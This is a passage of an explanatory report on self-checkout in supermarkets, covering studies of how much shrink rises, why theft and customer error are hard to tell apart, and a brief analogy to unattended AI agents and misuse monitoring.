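# How removing human attendants changes misuse and error: evidence from self-checkout and what it means for AI agents

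## What did the cashier do, and what is left when customers scan for themselves?

In self-checkout, customers scan their own purchases and pay at a machine or on a phone, without a cashier handling the goods. Supermarkets use it more than other shops do. In a study of 39 large retailers, the University of Leicester (2026) found that 54% of store transactions now go through self-checkout, and that store losses rose 22% on average in the first year after it was introduced. Some of the missing goods are stolen and others are taken by mistake, and retailers have trouble telling which.

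A cashier is an attendant, a person present at the point of use who can see, help and stop the user. A system is unattended when no person watches each transaction as it happens. Most self-checkout falls between attended and unattended.

### One trip at two tills

A shopper at a staffed till puts a carton of milk, a bag of loose grapes, four tins of cat food in different flavours and a bottle of wine on the belt. The cashier scans the milk and each tin, recognises the grapes, weighs them and enters them as grapes. Because the wine has an age limit and a security tag, the cashier looks at the shopper, asks for identification if in doubt about their age, and removes the tag. The cashier then glances into the trolley for anything left there, takes payment and hands over a receipt.

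At a self-checkout machine, the same shopper scans the milk, sets the grapes on a scale and searches a menu on the screen, where grapes and carrots are each one tap away but have different prices. The shopper has four tins and scans one of them four times, because that is quicker than finding each barcode. The machine stops when the shopper scans the wine. A supervisor leaves another customer, checks the shopper's age, removes the tag from the bottle and goes back. The shopper taps a card and leaves, and for most of the visit nobody has watched what went into the bag.

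The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' description of the occupation, *Cashiers*, lists scanning, taking payment, bagging, handling returns, answering questions and checking the age of anyone buying alcohol or tobacco. It does not list watching the customer, perhaps because this takes so little separate effort at a staffed till. Cashiers do learn to watch, though. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025) reports interviews with 22 current and former cashiers across the United States. In one, the manager of a small convenience store recalled two acronyms from his training, "BOB" for the bottom of the basket and "LISA" for "look inside for all items".

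Self-checkout divides this work among the customer, the machine and staff. The customer records the items, which includes naming loose goods, and usually bags them. The machine looks up prices, adds up the bill and takes the money. It may also do some verification, which means checking that the items recorded match the items taken. Many machines do this by weighing the bagging area and raising an alert when the weight does not fit the items scanned. Staff still help customers, check ages and deal with security tags, and they usually have to approve cancelling an item scanned by mistake.

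That member of staff is the supervisor, who covers several machines at once. ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the 'Front Line' of Retail Self-checkout* (2022), by an industry research group, surveyed more than 6,000 supervisors at nine large retailers. Age checks came up many times an hour for 62% of them, security tags for 59% and weight alerts for 56%. Asked to rank three parts of their role, 55% put helping the shopper first, 27% responding to alerts and only 18% stopping abuse of the system. The nine companies volunteered, so the figures may not hold for other chains, but they fit the cashiers' accounts in *Pseudo-Automation*. At a staffed till the cashier dealt with one customer from start to finish, whereas contact at self-checkout nearly always began with a problem.

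The supervisor therefore still watches customers, but only between calls for help. Self-checkout also mostly removes the separation between the person who records the goods and the person who pays for them. A customer who leaves an item unrecorded saves its price, whereas a cashier normally gains nothing. The cashier also has training and a reason to care about accuracy. A grocery cashier in California told Moradi and colleagues that being on the clock made him feel the need to be correct, and that unpaid customers do not feel it.

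Staffed tills have losses too. Cashiers make errors, and some pass goods through unscanned for friends, a fraud that retailers call sweethearting. Removing cashiers should prevent some of these losses, but ECR Retail Loss' *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018) found no data on how much they would fall when it tried to estimate the cost of self-checkout.

### The main types, and when they spread

Shops were handing work to customers long before self-checkout. In the nineteenth century, a clerk fetched, measured and wrapped whatever was on the customer's list. In 1916, the first Piggly Wiggly store in the United States let customers take packed goods off the shelves themselves. Cashiers still keyed in each price by hand until the barcode arrived in June 1974. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Supermarket Scanner Changed the Way We Buy Groceries Forever* describes the first scan, of a pack of chewing gum.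 Once a machine could read the product off the packet, an untrained person could record the items too.

The most common type is **fixed self-checkout**, a machine at the front of the store where customers scan and pay for their own goods. According to DW's *Our love-hate relationship with self-checkouts*, David Humble, who ran a US electronics firm, built a prototype in the early 1980s after a long wait in a Florida grocery queue, and a Kroger supermarket in Atlanta installed the first machines in 1986. The proportion of US supermarkets with self-checkout rose from 6% in 1999 to 38% in 2003, and it has since reached 96% of grocery stores, by one industry measure that Moradi and colleagues cite.

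With **Scan and Go**, customers carry a handheld device, scan each item as they pick it up, and pay at the end. The Dutch chain Albert Heijn pioneered it at its store in Geldermalsen, and The Independent reported that the company was extending it to 500 others. Safeway was the first supermarket chain in Britain to try it, in 1995, according to *Self-Checkout Comes of Age* by the scanner maker Zebra Technologies. At the five retailers that gave data to ECR Retail Loss for its 2018 study, Scan and Go made up only 2.82% of transactions.

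In a later variant, customers scan items with their own phone's camera through an app. Some versions also let them pay from anywhere in the shop, so they don't have to stop at a till. Sam's Club, Walmart's chain of membership warehouses, has offered this since 2016, and by February 2024 one in three members used it regularly, according to Walmart's *Leading Where It Matters Most* (2024). In October 2024 the chain opened a store in Grapevine, Texas, with no checkout lanes, but it was still calling the format a test in June 2025, according to Modern Retail's *Sam’s Club sees success in removing checkout lanes at one store* (2025).

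Camera-tracked stores remove scanning as well. In an Amazon Go store, customers scanned a code from an app to get in, took what they wanted and walked out, while cameras, sensors and weight pads worked out the bill. According to ECR Retail Loss' *Self Checkout*, the receipt arrived within 20 minutes. Amazon opened the first of these stores in Seattle in 2018. In January 2026, it announced that it would close the remaining stores, 14 by Fortune's (2026) count. It still sells the technology, Just Walk Out, to more than 360 locations that other firms run.

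Amazon and a news report disagree about how unattended these stores were. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that about 1,000 workers in India had to review roughly 70% of Just Walk Out transactions in 2022. Amazon denied that people were watching shoppers from afar and said the workers were labelling data, a normal part of training AI systems. If the report was right, people still checked most purchases, but they did so remotely and after the customer had left, when it was too late to help or stop anyone, though they could still correct the bill.

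Self-checkout is still growing, though unevenly. Manufacturers delivered nearly 220,000 terminals in 2025, and Datos Insights' *Global Self-Checkout Shipments Return to Historic Highs* forecasts almost 2.3 million installed worldwide by 2031. But the US market shrank in 2024 before recovering, and Target, Walmart and Dollar General have all cut back on self-checkout lanes, often citing theft.

Any figure for a store's self-checkout share needs a note of whether it is a share of transactions or of sales. The 54% in the Leicester study is a share of transactions. Neerman (2026) points out in *Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage* that the share of sales is 41%, because customers take small baskets to the machines and large ones to the cashiers. A loss rate per visit and a loss rate per euro will therefore give different pictures of the same store.

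### Shrink, and why it hides its causes

Retailers measure missing goods as shrink, the gap between the stock a store should have and the stock it counts. Suppose a store starts with no shampoo, buys 1,000 bottles over the year and records 900 sales. It should have 100 bottles left. If staff count only 93, the shrink is seven bottles. The retailer adds up these gaps across all its products and usually states the total as a share of sales, often in basis points (hundredths of a percent). A store that sells €10 million of goods a year and has shrink of 50 basis points is missing €50,000 of stock.

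The count comes late and shows only a total. Stores often count their full stock just once a year, as ECR Retail Loss noted in 2018. One of the seven bottles may have gone out under a coat in March, another past a self-checkout scanner in July, and a third may never have come off the delivery lorry, but the count does not show how or when each was lost. A store that installs self-checkout in May and counts in January gets a single figure for the months before and after, which also includes the effects of any change in local shoplifting or staffing.

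Retailers do not agree on the starting level of shrink. ECR Retail Loss used an average of 0.67% of sales for grocery shrink in its 2018 report, while its 2022 survey of supervisors cited estimates of about 1.50%. The same extra loss would look more than twice as serious against the lower figure.

For years this uncertainty suited the people who wanted the machines. A loss-prevention manager interviewed for the 2018 report said that everybody knew self-checkout had a cost, but "no one had truly measured it", so the operations team could dismiss any number. A store that cannot measure what self-checkout costs it will also struggle to tell whether a new camera or an extra supervisor has helped. The better studies therefore supplement shrink figures with video of the tills or staff who re-scan customers' baskets.

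### How goods go unpaid for

A few kinds of events account for most of the trouble at self-checkout machines. Some leave clearer traces in the store's records than others, which makes them easier to find later.

| Event | What happens | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Missed scan | An item goes into the bag without the customer recording it | Nothing until the stock count, when the item is missing |
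| Look-up error | The customer weighs grapes and selects carrots | A sale of carrots; at the count, too few grapes and too many carrots |
| Swapped barcode | The customer scans the barcode of a cheaper product | A sale of the cheaper product, with the same mismatch at the count |
| Walkaway | The customer scans goods and leaves without paying | A list of items with no payment against it |
| Double scan | The customer records one item twice | One sale too many; at the count, one item too many |

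Missed scans are the most frequent of the losses, according to the University of Leicester. They are also the hardest to trace, because an unscanned item leaves no record. Walkaways, in which customers scan items but leave without paying, are much rarer and cost far more each time, but the machine records exactly what was taken. Retailers can search their transaction data for these unpaid baskets and match them to camera footage.

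Swapping a barcode is hard to do by accident. With missed scans, look-up errors and walkaways, it is rarely possible to tell from the record whether the customer did it on purpose. A customer buying grapes may select carrots to save money or because grapes were three screens down the menu. Some of the 18 retailers that answered the survey in ECR Retail Loss' *Tackling the Self-Checkout “Walkaway” Problem* described customers who tapped a card, did not notice that the payment had failed, and walked away believing they had paid.

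Scan and Go allows its own version of the swap, in which a customer scans a cheap item in the aisle, puts it back and takes a more expensive one. Customers can abuse coupons at any machine, typically by using the same one several times.

A double scan is the opposite of a missed scan, because the customer pays for the same item twice. At three retailers with reliable records of both kinds of error, 23% of the item errors that staff found when re-scanning Scan and Go baskets were double scans, and the other 77% were missed scans. A fair estimate of loss has to subtract the money that double scans bring in. Double scans still cause problems for the store, because its stock records include a sale that never happened and its ordering system may order goods it does not need.

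The shopper with the four tins of cat food caused this less visible kind of loss. All four tins cost the same, so the store received the right money, but its records now show four tins of chicken sold and none of beef or fish. If this happens often enough, the shelf runs out of beef while the system still lists plenty in stock. Stock records also become wrong when a customer scans only one item of a buy-one-get-one-free pair, assuming that the free one doesn't need scanning. Neither customer has stolen anything, and shrink measured in money may barely change, but the store loses later sales.

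### The parallel with AI agents

The retail case is useful for thinking about artificial intelligence because in both, a person who used to watch each step is being removed. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running software, sending messages or buying things. Its operator is the organisation that deploys it and is responsible for it, as the store is for its machines. An employee who does such a task by hand sees every step. An agent running unattended may take many steps before anyone looks, and the operator then depends on misuse monitoring, which means watching how a system is used in order to find, stop and learn from harmful or forbidden use.

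## How much more do stores lose when customers check themselves out?

Stores with fixed self-checkout usually lose more stock than stores without it. In the largest study so far, published in June 2026, the gap averaged 33%, and shrink rose 22% on average in the first year after stores installed the machines. Earlier estimates range from no measurable difference to 147%. Some of that variation arises because chains differ in how closely they supervise the machines and how many customers use them, but much of it comes from differences in how the losses were calculated. The studies provide better evidence of the size of the gap than of its cause, since none can rule out that stores with machines would have lost more anyway.

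### 2011: little or no effect

The first claims about self-checkout's effect on shrink came from companies selling the equipment. A 1995 report by NCR, which makes self-checkout machines, supposedly found that they reduced shrink. Adrian Beck, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, searched for the report while writing ECR Retail Loss' *The Impact and Control of Losses at the Self Checkout* (2011) but never found a copy. A retailer that NCR had apparently consulted told him it had supplied no evidence of lower shrink. IBM, another supplier, made a similar claim without explaining where the research came from.

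To improve on this, Beck asked four British retailers for data on 40 stores each that had received self-checkout about a year earlier, plus a control group of similar stores that had not. Only one retailer came close to supplying what he asked for. The others lacked reliable past figures or could not identify enough stores, and one had launched home delivery from the same stores at the same time as self-checkout, so nobody could separate the two effects.

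The retailer that came closest, Retailer A, shared its own study. It compared 66 stores that had self-checkout with 38 that did not, all of which it rated as critical security risks. Over 12 months, shrink in the two groups differed by 3 basis points, which was not statistically significant. Retailer A also followed 27 stores from 12 weeks before installation to 12 weeks after, and their shrink changed by about as much as shrink across the whole company. At a second retailer, whose figures Beck trusted much less, shrink rose by 20 basis points in five stores. Beck concluded that self-checkout had little or no effect on shrink, and took the same view in a journal article, *Self-Scan Checkouts and Retail Loss* (2011).

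The oddest result came from an American chain that used cameras, software and human reviewers to spot unscanned goods at staffed and self-checkout tills. Over a year, cashiers failed to scan nearly 30,000 of 425 million items, or 0.007%. Customers at self-checkout left 554 of 23 million unscanned, or 0.002%. Cashiers therefore seemed about three times as likely as customers to leave an item unscanned.

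Those rates are hard to believe. The University of Leicester reports that at least 1% of self-checkout transactions in the 2026 study included a missed scan. If the American chain's baskets averaged ten items, its 23 million items made up 2.3 million transactions, and a 1% rate would mean 23,000 missed scans instead of 554. The system probably caught only a small fraction of them. Its comparison of cashiers and customers holds only if it was equally good at catching missed scans by each group.

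Only about 5% of that chain's scanned items went through self-checkout. Even if 1% of the goods passing through the machines went unpaid, that would add only 5 basis points to shrink, which a small comparison could easily miss. If Retailer A's share was also low, stores that rely heavily on self-checkout could lose much more than its 3 basis points.

### 2018: much larger losses

Beck had more data for the study that ECR Retail Loss published in 2018. Thirteen retailers with combined sales of €586 billion took part. Several others agreed to join but withdrew because they found they had no useful figures on self-checkout. Four retailers could compare shrink in stores with and without fixed self-checkout machines.

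| Retailer | Shrink without self-checkout (share of sales) | Shrink with self-checkout | Difference as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grocer, three years of data | 0.39% | 0.52% | 33% |
| Second grocer, one year | 0.67% | 1.27% | 90% |
| Third grocer, two years, machines that weigh bagged goods | 0.62% | 1.00% | 52% |
| Third grocer, two years, machines that do not | 0.62% | 1.63% | 147% |
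| Non-grocer | Not published | 6 basis points higher | 8% |

The third grocer's shrink rates imply differences of 61% and 163%, so either the rates or the percentages contain an error. The 147% figure comes from just 32 stores, in a chain where more than 1,800 had no self-checkout. The non-grocer had at most four machines in a store, and a supervisor watched them closely. That may explain why its difference was small, though it also sold different goods.

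Beck then looked at whether stores that used the machines more also lost more. Two retailers supplied figures for just over 2,000 stores, and he converted the losses to an index to hide the companies' identities. The index was 100 for stores where the percentage of transactions made at self-checkout was in the low 30s, and it rose steadily to 121 for stores where that percentage was in the high 50s. A similar index from another retailer rose with the number of machines in the store.

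Beck read the index's 21 extra points as 21 basis points and divided them by an average grocery shrink of 0.67% of sales, which gave a 31% increase. But an index of 121 normally means 21% more than the starting level, whatever that level is. Unless he built the index in an unusual way, the increase should be 21%, so the trend is still upward.

The third kind of evidence was video from two companies. One used software to detect unscanned items, and the other had trained observers watch every self-checkout transaction in 20 stores for a week. Missed scans came to 0.44% of the €72 billion of self-checkout sales in the combined data. Since the machines handled 27% of the two companies' sales by value, missed scans cost them 0.12% of all sales, or about 9.5% of their total shrink. Both companies had turned off the machines' weight checks, mainly to reduce alerts, so their losses may have been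 higher than usual.

### The rule of thumb

The video figure gives a rule for predicting losses. If a store moves another 1% of its sales to self-checkout and 0.44% of those goods go unscanned, it loses 0.44% of 1% of its sales, or 0.44 basis points. That estimate leaves out look-up errors, swapped barcodes and walkaways, so Beck raised it to 1 basis point of extra shrink for each 1% of self-checkout share, relying partly on his "own reflections and experience".

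Put another way, the rule assumes that customers leave without paying for 1% of everything that goes through the machines. Video supports a little under half of that. The rest is Beck's allowance for losses that nobody had measured. (For Scan and Go, full audits at one retailer suggested a rate about ten times higher.)

At a 50% share, the rule predicts 50 extra basis points of shrink. That raises average shrink from 0.67% to 1.17%, a 75% increase, which is the figure in the 2018 study's summary. ECR Retail Loss' *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (2023) applied the same rule to a grocer with shrink of 1.50%. The extra 50 basis points raise that grocer's shrink to 2.00%, a 33% increase, although the study reported it as 30%. In both cases, a store with €10 million in annual sales loses an extra €50,000.

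Beck derived the rule from the value of sales, but the 75% example describes a store with 50% of its transactions at self-checkout. At the 2026 ratio Neerman reported, 54% of transactions to 41% of sales, half of transactions would be about 38% of sales. The rule would then predict 38 extra basis points instead of 50, a rise of 57% on the lower base or 25% on the higher one.

So one rule, applied to one store, can produce 75%, 57%, 33% or 25%, depending on the base and share used. Comparing published percentages therefore requires converting them back into basis points and knowing what share of sales went through the machines. The 0.67% base is the average for the companies in a 2014 ECR study. Some of them probably had self-checkout already, so it does not show what a store without the machines would lose.

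### 2026: the biggest study, and a puzzle

Matt Hopkins, a professor of criminology at Leicester, led the 2026 study, which ECR Retail Loss commissioned. The Grocer, a trade magazine, reported that the 39 retailers in the study have a combined annual turnover of €1 trillion and come from 11 countries, mostly in Europe but also including the United States, Canada, Australia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

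The Grocer described the 22% first-year increase as a rise in losses "through theft", but the university's announcement calls it a rise in store losses, which include customers' mistakes. According to Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026), losses again tended to rise with self-checkout share, though the effect varied widely between retailers, store formats and types of customer.

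Hopkins's averages of 22% and 33% suggest that Beck's rule is too high, at least for a grocer with low shrink. If self-checkout handles 41% of sales, the rule predicts 41 extra basis points of shrink, a 61% rise on a base of 0.67%. The base would have to be about 1.24% to match Hopkins's 33%. Counting only the missed scans measured in the 2018 videos lowers the prediction to 18 basis points, a 27% rise on the 0.67% base, which falls between Hopkins's two averages. This check is rough because Hopkins averaged across chains with different levels of shrink, but it gives retailers a reason to try a figure lower than one basis point per 1% of sales before accepting the rule.

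The study also found that total losses are no higher today than in 2018, according to Convenience Store, another trade magazine. The Grocer reported that self-checkout losses have grown as a share of store sales. Both can be true if losses elsewhere in the store have fallen.

Dremin, who writes a retail newsletter, gives figures for this shift that are not in the university's announcement. His 2018 figures match Beck's. The last two rows below are calculated from the rows above them.

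| Measure | 2018 study | Updated estimate (2024), per Dremin |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checkout losses as a share of self-checkout sales | 0.44% | 0.46% |
| Self-checkout losses as a share of all store sales | 0.12% | 0.28% |
| Self-checkout losses as a share of all store losses | 9.5% | 28.5% |
| Implied total losses as a share of sales | 1.27% | 0.98% |
| Implied losses elsewhere as a share of sales | 1.15% | 0.70% |

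Suppose a store lost €100 in 2018, €9.50 of it at self-checkout. If it still loses €100 but now loses €28.50 of that at self-checkout, its losses elsewhere have fallen from €90.50 to €71.50, or by 21%. Dremin's figures imply that losses elsewhere fell by more than this, and that total losses fell too.

His exact numbers should be read with caution because they are inconsistent. A loss of 0.46% on 41% of sales would be 0.19% of all sales, not 0.28%, so the figures may come from different groups of retailers. He also gives a formula under which stores lose an extra 0.30% to 0.48% of sales for every 10% of transactions that move to self-checkout. At a 54% share, that would be at least 1.6% of sales, well above the total loss that his own table implies, so the formula is almost certainly garbled.

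The direction of his figures is easier to accept. The loss on each euro of self-checkout sales barely changed, but the machines' share of sales grew from 27% to 41%, so more of a store's losses now happen at self-checkout. Some of that increase may also come from wider counting, because the 2018 figure covered only missed scans.

In the *Global Study*, 93 retailers estimated on average that self-checkout caused 20% of their unexplained store losses, and the third of them that had done their own research estimated 23%. Hopkins's comparison implies a similar share. If a store without self-checkout loses €100 and one with it loses €133, and self-checkout caused the whole difference, then it accounts for a quarter of the second store's losses.

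Convenience Store took the flat total as a sign that the industry is learning to manage self-checkout. If Dremin's figures are right, that cannot be the whole explanation, because the loss rate at the machines did not fall. Some losses may have moved to self-checkout. A shopper who once hid cheese in a coat may now bag it unscanned, and a customer may now fail to scan a tin that a cashier would also have missed, so the store would have lost both items anyway. Losses may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to checkouts, and part of the change may reflect who took part, since the 2018 and 2026 studies covered different companies.

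### Did the machines cause the extra losses?

Retailers do not choose stores for self-checkout at random, because they have most to gain in busy stores with long queues, and those stores may already lose more to shoplifting. Suppose a busy city store has shrink of 0.9% and a quiet one 0.7%. If the chain puts machines in the city store and they have no effect on shrink, the city store will still show 29% more shrink than the quiet one. Beck could not establish whether the stores in his 2018 comparisons were well matched, and he lacked the data to adjust for differences between them. The same problem affects the link between loss and self-checkout share.

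The choice of stores can also hide losses. Beck noted in 2011 that many loss-prevention managers had doubts about putting the machines in high-risk stores, and a chain that followed their advice would install them where shrink was already low. Dollar General, an American discount chain, removed self-checkout from 300 of its highest-shrink stores, according to Dremin. A later comparison would count those stores as ones without self-checkout, which could make the machines look harmless.

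Hopkins's 22% avoids part of this problem because it compares stores before and after they introduced self-checkout. But it also includes the effects of anything else that changed during the year. In the United States, retailers reported 12.4% fewer shoplifting incidents in 2025 than in 2024, according to EMARKETER's *As shrink rates fall, retailers may have room to eliminate some store friction*. A store that installed machines during that decline might have shown a smaller rise in shrink than the machines caused, and one that installed them while theft was rising would have shown a larger one. A first-year figure also doesn't show whether losses stay high once customers and staff are used to the system.

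The 0.44% from the 2018 videos covers what customers failed to scan, but doesn't subtract what cashiers would have missed with the same goods. Part of that loss would therefore have happened at staffed tills anyway. Shrink for the whole store includes losses at both kinds of till, so Hopkins's before-and-after figure is a better guide to the net loss, despite its other problems.

Grabango, which sold camera-based checkout technology as an alternative to self-checkout, used computer vision to compare what shoppers picked up with what they paid for in nearly 5,000 transactions at both kinds of till. According to a company press release reported by Retail Customer Experience, losses were 3.5% of sales at self-checkout and 0.21% with cashiers, a ratio of nearly 17 to 1. The American chain in Beck's 2011 study had found higher losses with cashiers.

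Grabango's 3.5% loss rate cannot be typical of grocers. If self-checkout handled 41% of a store's sales, that rate would cost the store 1.4% of all sales, about twice what Beck took as the average grocer's shrink from every cause. The figure may be accurate for the small sample of stores it came from, but Grabango had an interest in a high figure, just as NCR had in a low one in 1995.

The retailers in Beck's and Hopkins's studies volunteered, and Beck's also needed usable data. Companies worried about self-checkout losses may be more likely to have measured them. NCR partly funded the 2018 study, but the results were bad for NCR's product, so the funding does not seem to have biased them in NCR's favour.

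Even with these faults, the evidence makes it very likely that self-checkout adds to losses. Nearly all the comparisons since 2018 find higher losses with self-checkout, and losses rise with use. The size of the increase is far less certain. For a grocer with about half its transactions at the machines, a 20% increase in shrink is a reasonable working figure, but the true average could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

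### How to measure it properly

A chain planning to put self-checkout in 200 stores could settle much of this question by randomly choosing 100 to get the machines first and leaving the other 100 as they are for a year. Random choice would tend to spread busy and quiet stores across both groups. Staff would count the same products in all 200 stores every month, starting well before installation, and the chain would avoid other changes that affected only one group.

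The chain would then compare the change in shrink between the two groups, which researchers call a difference-in-differences design. Suppose shrink rises from 1.00% to 1.25% of sales in the stores with machines and from 1.00% to 1.10% in the others. Then the machines added 15 of the 25 basis points, because shrink would have risen by the other 10 anyway. Staff could also re-scan a random sample of baskets at both kinds of till to show how much loss had moved from cashiers to customers. When the second 100 stores got their machines, the chain could check whether the same rise followed.

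A chain that cannot assign machines to stores at random can match each store that gets them with a similar one that does not, and compare the changes in the same way. Researchers have already done this kind of work on self-checkout, but to study sales rather than losses. *From Human Cashiers to Machine*, by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, used difference-in-differences to study sales and labour productivity at a large Korean retailer. *The Impact of Self‐Checkout Technology on Shopping Behavior in B2B Retail* (2026) combined difference-in-differences with matching to study how business customers' purchases changed. The University of Illinois described research that used every afternoon transaction from 51 stores over three years to study which products people prefer to scan themselves.

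Tills produce that kind of data automatically, whereas most losses show up only at the next stock count.

Among the studies of shrink, Retailer A's 2011 comparison came closest to this design, because the company compared the change in shrink at 27 stores with the change across the chain. But 27 stores over 12 weeks is too small a test to rule out a moderate effect. Hopkins's 33% may rest on better comparisons than Beck's results do, since Retail Customer Experience described the stores without machines as "comparable locations". The university's announcement does not explain how the researchers matched the stores, and the researchers called for more rigorous measurement of self-checkout losses. None of these studies assigned the machines to stores at random.

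Chains that are removing self-checkout machines could measure the machines' effect on shrink by choosing at random which stores lose them first. Dollar General instead started with the stores where shrink was highest. That is sensible for the business, but it makes the effect hard to measure, because stores that have had an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year whatever the company does.

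## How much of the loss is theft and how much is mistakes?

Retailers don't know how much of the loss is theft. In the 2026 study, their guesses ranged from 6% to 80%, according to the University of Leicester. Convenience Store reports that this range covers only missed scans, so it can't be explained by some companies counting walkaways and others leaving them out. The evidence suggests that mistakes make up most of the incidents at fixed self-checkout. Theft's share of the money lost is harder to judge and could be above or below half.

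In 2022, ECR Retail Loss asked 93 retailers, mostly through their loss-prevention staff, what percentage of self-checkout losses was malicious, counting deliberate missed scans, swapped items and walkaways. The average was 48%, which gives equal weight to the figures for fixed self-checkout (43%), Scan and Go (46%) and scanning with the customer's own phone (54%). Fixed machines handle far more shopping than the other two, so 43% describes a typical store better.

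Most of these answers were opinions. Only 32% of the retailers had done their own research on fixed self-checkout, and they put the share at 41% on average. Those with research on Scan and Go put it at 56%, ten points above the overall average, but there were at most about nine of them.

In an ECR Retail Loss survey, more than 6,000 supervisors estimated, on average, that theft accounts for 51% of the loss. About a quarter chose a figure between 21% and 40%, and another quarter chose one between 61% and 80%. Staff who had worked at the machines longer and more often averaged 53%, perhaps because they had become better at spotting theft, or just more suspicious. The survey used a sliding scale from 0% to 100%, and people who are unsure tend to stop near the middle of such a scale, so 51% is weak evidence that the true share is near half.

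Some of the disagreement may come from people counting different things. Suppose a store has 50 missed scans worth €2.50 each, ten of them deliberate, and one deliberate walkaway worth €88. Theft then accounts for 20% of the missed scans, 22% of all incidents and 53% of the money lost.

### Why a missed scan looks the same either way

ECR Retail Loss used video in its 2018 study to estimate how much went unscanned at self-checkout, but it could not say with any confidence why. For example, a customer might pass a pack of cheese over the scanner and bag it without the machine registering it. The barcode may have been creased, and the customer may have mistaken a beep from the next machine for their own. Or the customer may have deliberately covered the barcode with a thumb. The video would look the same in both cases, and the cheese would be missing from the sales record.

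A thief caught with an unscanned item can call it a mistake, and the store has little evidence to disprove that. The Miami Herald called this "plausible deniability."

Some reports assume that unpaid items were stolen. In its coverage of the Grabango study, the trade publication CSP Daily News described part-paid baskets as the most common and costly form of shoplifting at self-checkout, and gave the example of a shopper with three cans of soda who scans two. Grabango's cameras could establish that the third can went unpaid, but not that the shopper knew.

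### Clues in the errors

Audits can help separate theft from mistakes because they also find errors that cost the customer money. In Scan and Go baskets, as noted earlier, missed scans outnumbered double scans by 77 to 23. Nobody double-scans to steal, so the double scans give a rough idea of how often people make mistakes.

If honest customers missed items exactly as often as they scanned them twice, then 23 of every 77 missed scans would be honest, and the other 54, or 70%, would be deliberate. But honest customers may miss more items than they scan twice, because they can forget an item at the bottom of the trolley and have a good reason to get a double charge removed if they notice it on the screen. If they miss two items for every one they scan twice, the deliberate share falls to 40%, and at three to one it falls to 10%.

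So the result depends almost entirely on a ratio that the audits do not provide. Cashiers' errors would be a useful benchmark because a cashier normally gains nothing from an error in either direction, although cashiers, unlike shoppers, are trained. The 77% may also be too high, because staff who re-scan only a few items will rarely notice that an item was scanned twice.

ECR Retail Loss also found that missed items and double-scanned items were worth nearly the same on average. Missed items would have had a higher average value if thieves had been picking out expensive goods, so this suggests accidents or theft of ordinary groceries.

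One British grocer's Scan and Go audits found 486,000 unscanned items in a year, worth just over €1.2 million, or about €2.50 each. Reusable carrier bags were the most common, at 1.5% of the items, followed by loose bananas and semi-skimmed milk. Fruit, vegetables and dairy products filled 17 of the top 20 places. These look like items people forget or find awkward to scan, though some shoppers may not scan bags because they feel a bag is, or should be, free.

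But bananas and milk are also among the items people buy most often. A shop that sells a million bunches of bananas and 10,000 jars of saffron can find more unscanned bananas even if its customers are far more likely to leave out the saffron. To learn anything about intent, the grocer would have to divide the number of missed items by the number sold for each product.

The list looks more suspicious when ranked by value, with packs of 20 bottles of Budweiser first and alcohol in eight of the top 20 places, though expensive products tend to lead any ranking by value, whatever the reason for the error. The Budweiser packs also carried several barcodes, which the retailer thought was confusing customers. Another alcoholic product had its shipping barcode visible next to the ordinary one, and a customer who scanned the shipping code could believe the sale had gone through when the system had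 recorded nothing.

The list contained more than 52,000 different products, and the top 20 made up only 6% of the items and 3.4% of the value. This spread may be the list's most informative feature, because thieves with a few favourite targets would leave a more concentrated pattern than people who skip whatever happens to be in their hand.

It is hard to tell theft from mistakes by how customers react to prompts. When a screen asks shoppers to check or re-scan an item, they correct the error in more than 80% of cases, according to the University of Leicester. An honest person would do this, but so would a sensible thief, because the prompt lets them fix the problem without admitting guilt. Retailers want prompts to work this way. One interviewee in the 2018 study described teaching attendants to turn a possible theft into a "coaching moment", treating it as misuse of the machine so that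 nobody has to mention stealing. Customers who correct nothing are not necessarily thieves, since some of them will have had nothing to correct.

Repeated errors in a shopper's favour would be better evidence of theft than a single error. In the 2022 survey, 62% of retailers with Scan and Go required a loyalty card, so many of them could look at one customer's errors over time. But honest shoppers can also show this pattern by chance. If three in four of a careless shopper's errors favour the shopper, there is about a 6% chance that ten in a row will. Among 10,000 careless shoppers with ten errors each, about 560 honest people would look like thieves.

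Colin Peacock, who coordinates ECR Retail Loss's work, told The Grocer that ordinary people making everyday mistakes cause most self-checkout loss. For missed scans, the clues fit that view better than the 80% estimate, though none proves it. Hopkins says the biggest gains come from making accuracy easier, not from trying to read customers' intent. That is sensible advice about the machines, but a retailer still has to form some view of intent before it accuses or bans a customer.

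### What customers admit

LendingTree's *69% of Self-Checkout Users Think It Makes Stealing Easier*, a 2023 survey of about 2,000 American consumers by the online loan marketplace, found that 15% of self-checkout users said they had deliberately taken an item without scanning it and 21% said they had done so by accident. When LendingTree asked again in October 2025, the figures were 27% and 36%, the Miami Herald reported.

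We can't work out from the survey what share of the loss is theft. Dividing 27 by the total of 63 gives 43%, the same as the retailers' own average for fixed machines, but the match means nothing because the survey counts people, not losses. Someone who steals every week counts the same as someone who stole once, and one person can be in both groups. People also can't report mistakes they never noticed, and some thieves will remember their thefts as accidents.

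LendingTree blamed high prices for the rise in deliberate theft. That may be part of it, but accidents rose almost as much, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 1.8 for theft, and high prices should not make people more careless. Both figures would also rise if people were using self-checkout more often, or if the second sample were more willing to admit to either.

Young adults stood out in the 2023 survey. *Gen Z loves self-checkout because it makes shoplifting easy* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported that 31% of Generation Z respondents admitted taking items on purpose and 46% said they planned to take the most expensive item in their cart. If many shoppers acted on that plan, missed items should be worth clearly more than double-scanned ones, but the audits found hardly any difference in value.

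The wording of a question can change how much theft a survey appears to show. The Grocer's 2025 survey asked more than 1,000 British shoppers whether they had ever failed to scan an item, and 63% said "never". The question covers deliberate theft as well as mistakes, such as a creased barcode that won't scan or a forgotten bag. The Hoot Leeds, a local news site, reported the survey under a headline about one in three shoppers admitting to stealing. The same survey found that 38% had entered the wrong loose item, which is also easy to do by accident.

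An accidental loss can also become deliberate later. Of those who told LendingTree in 2023 that they had taken something by accident, 61% kept it and 29% returned it. If a customer finds an unpaid steak while unpacking at home and keeps it, whether the loss counts as theft depends on whether the retailer is classifying the mistake at the till or the later decision to keep the steak.

### How small error rates add up

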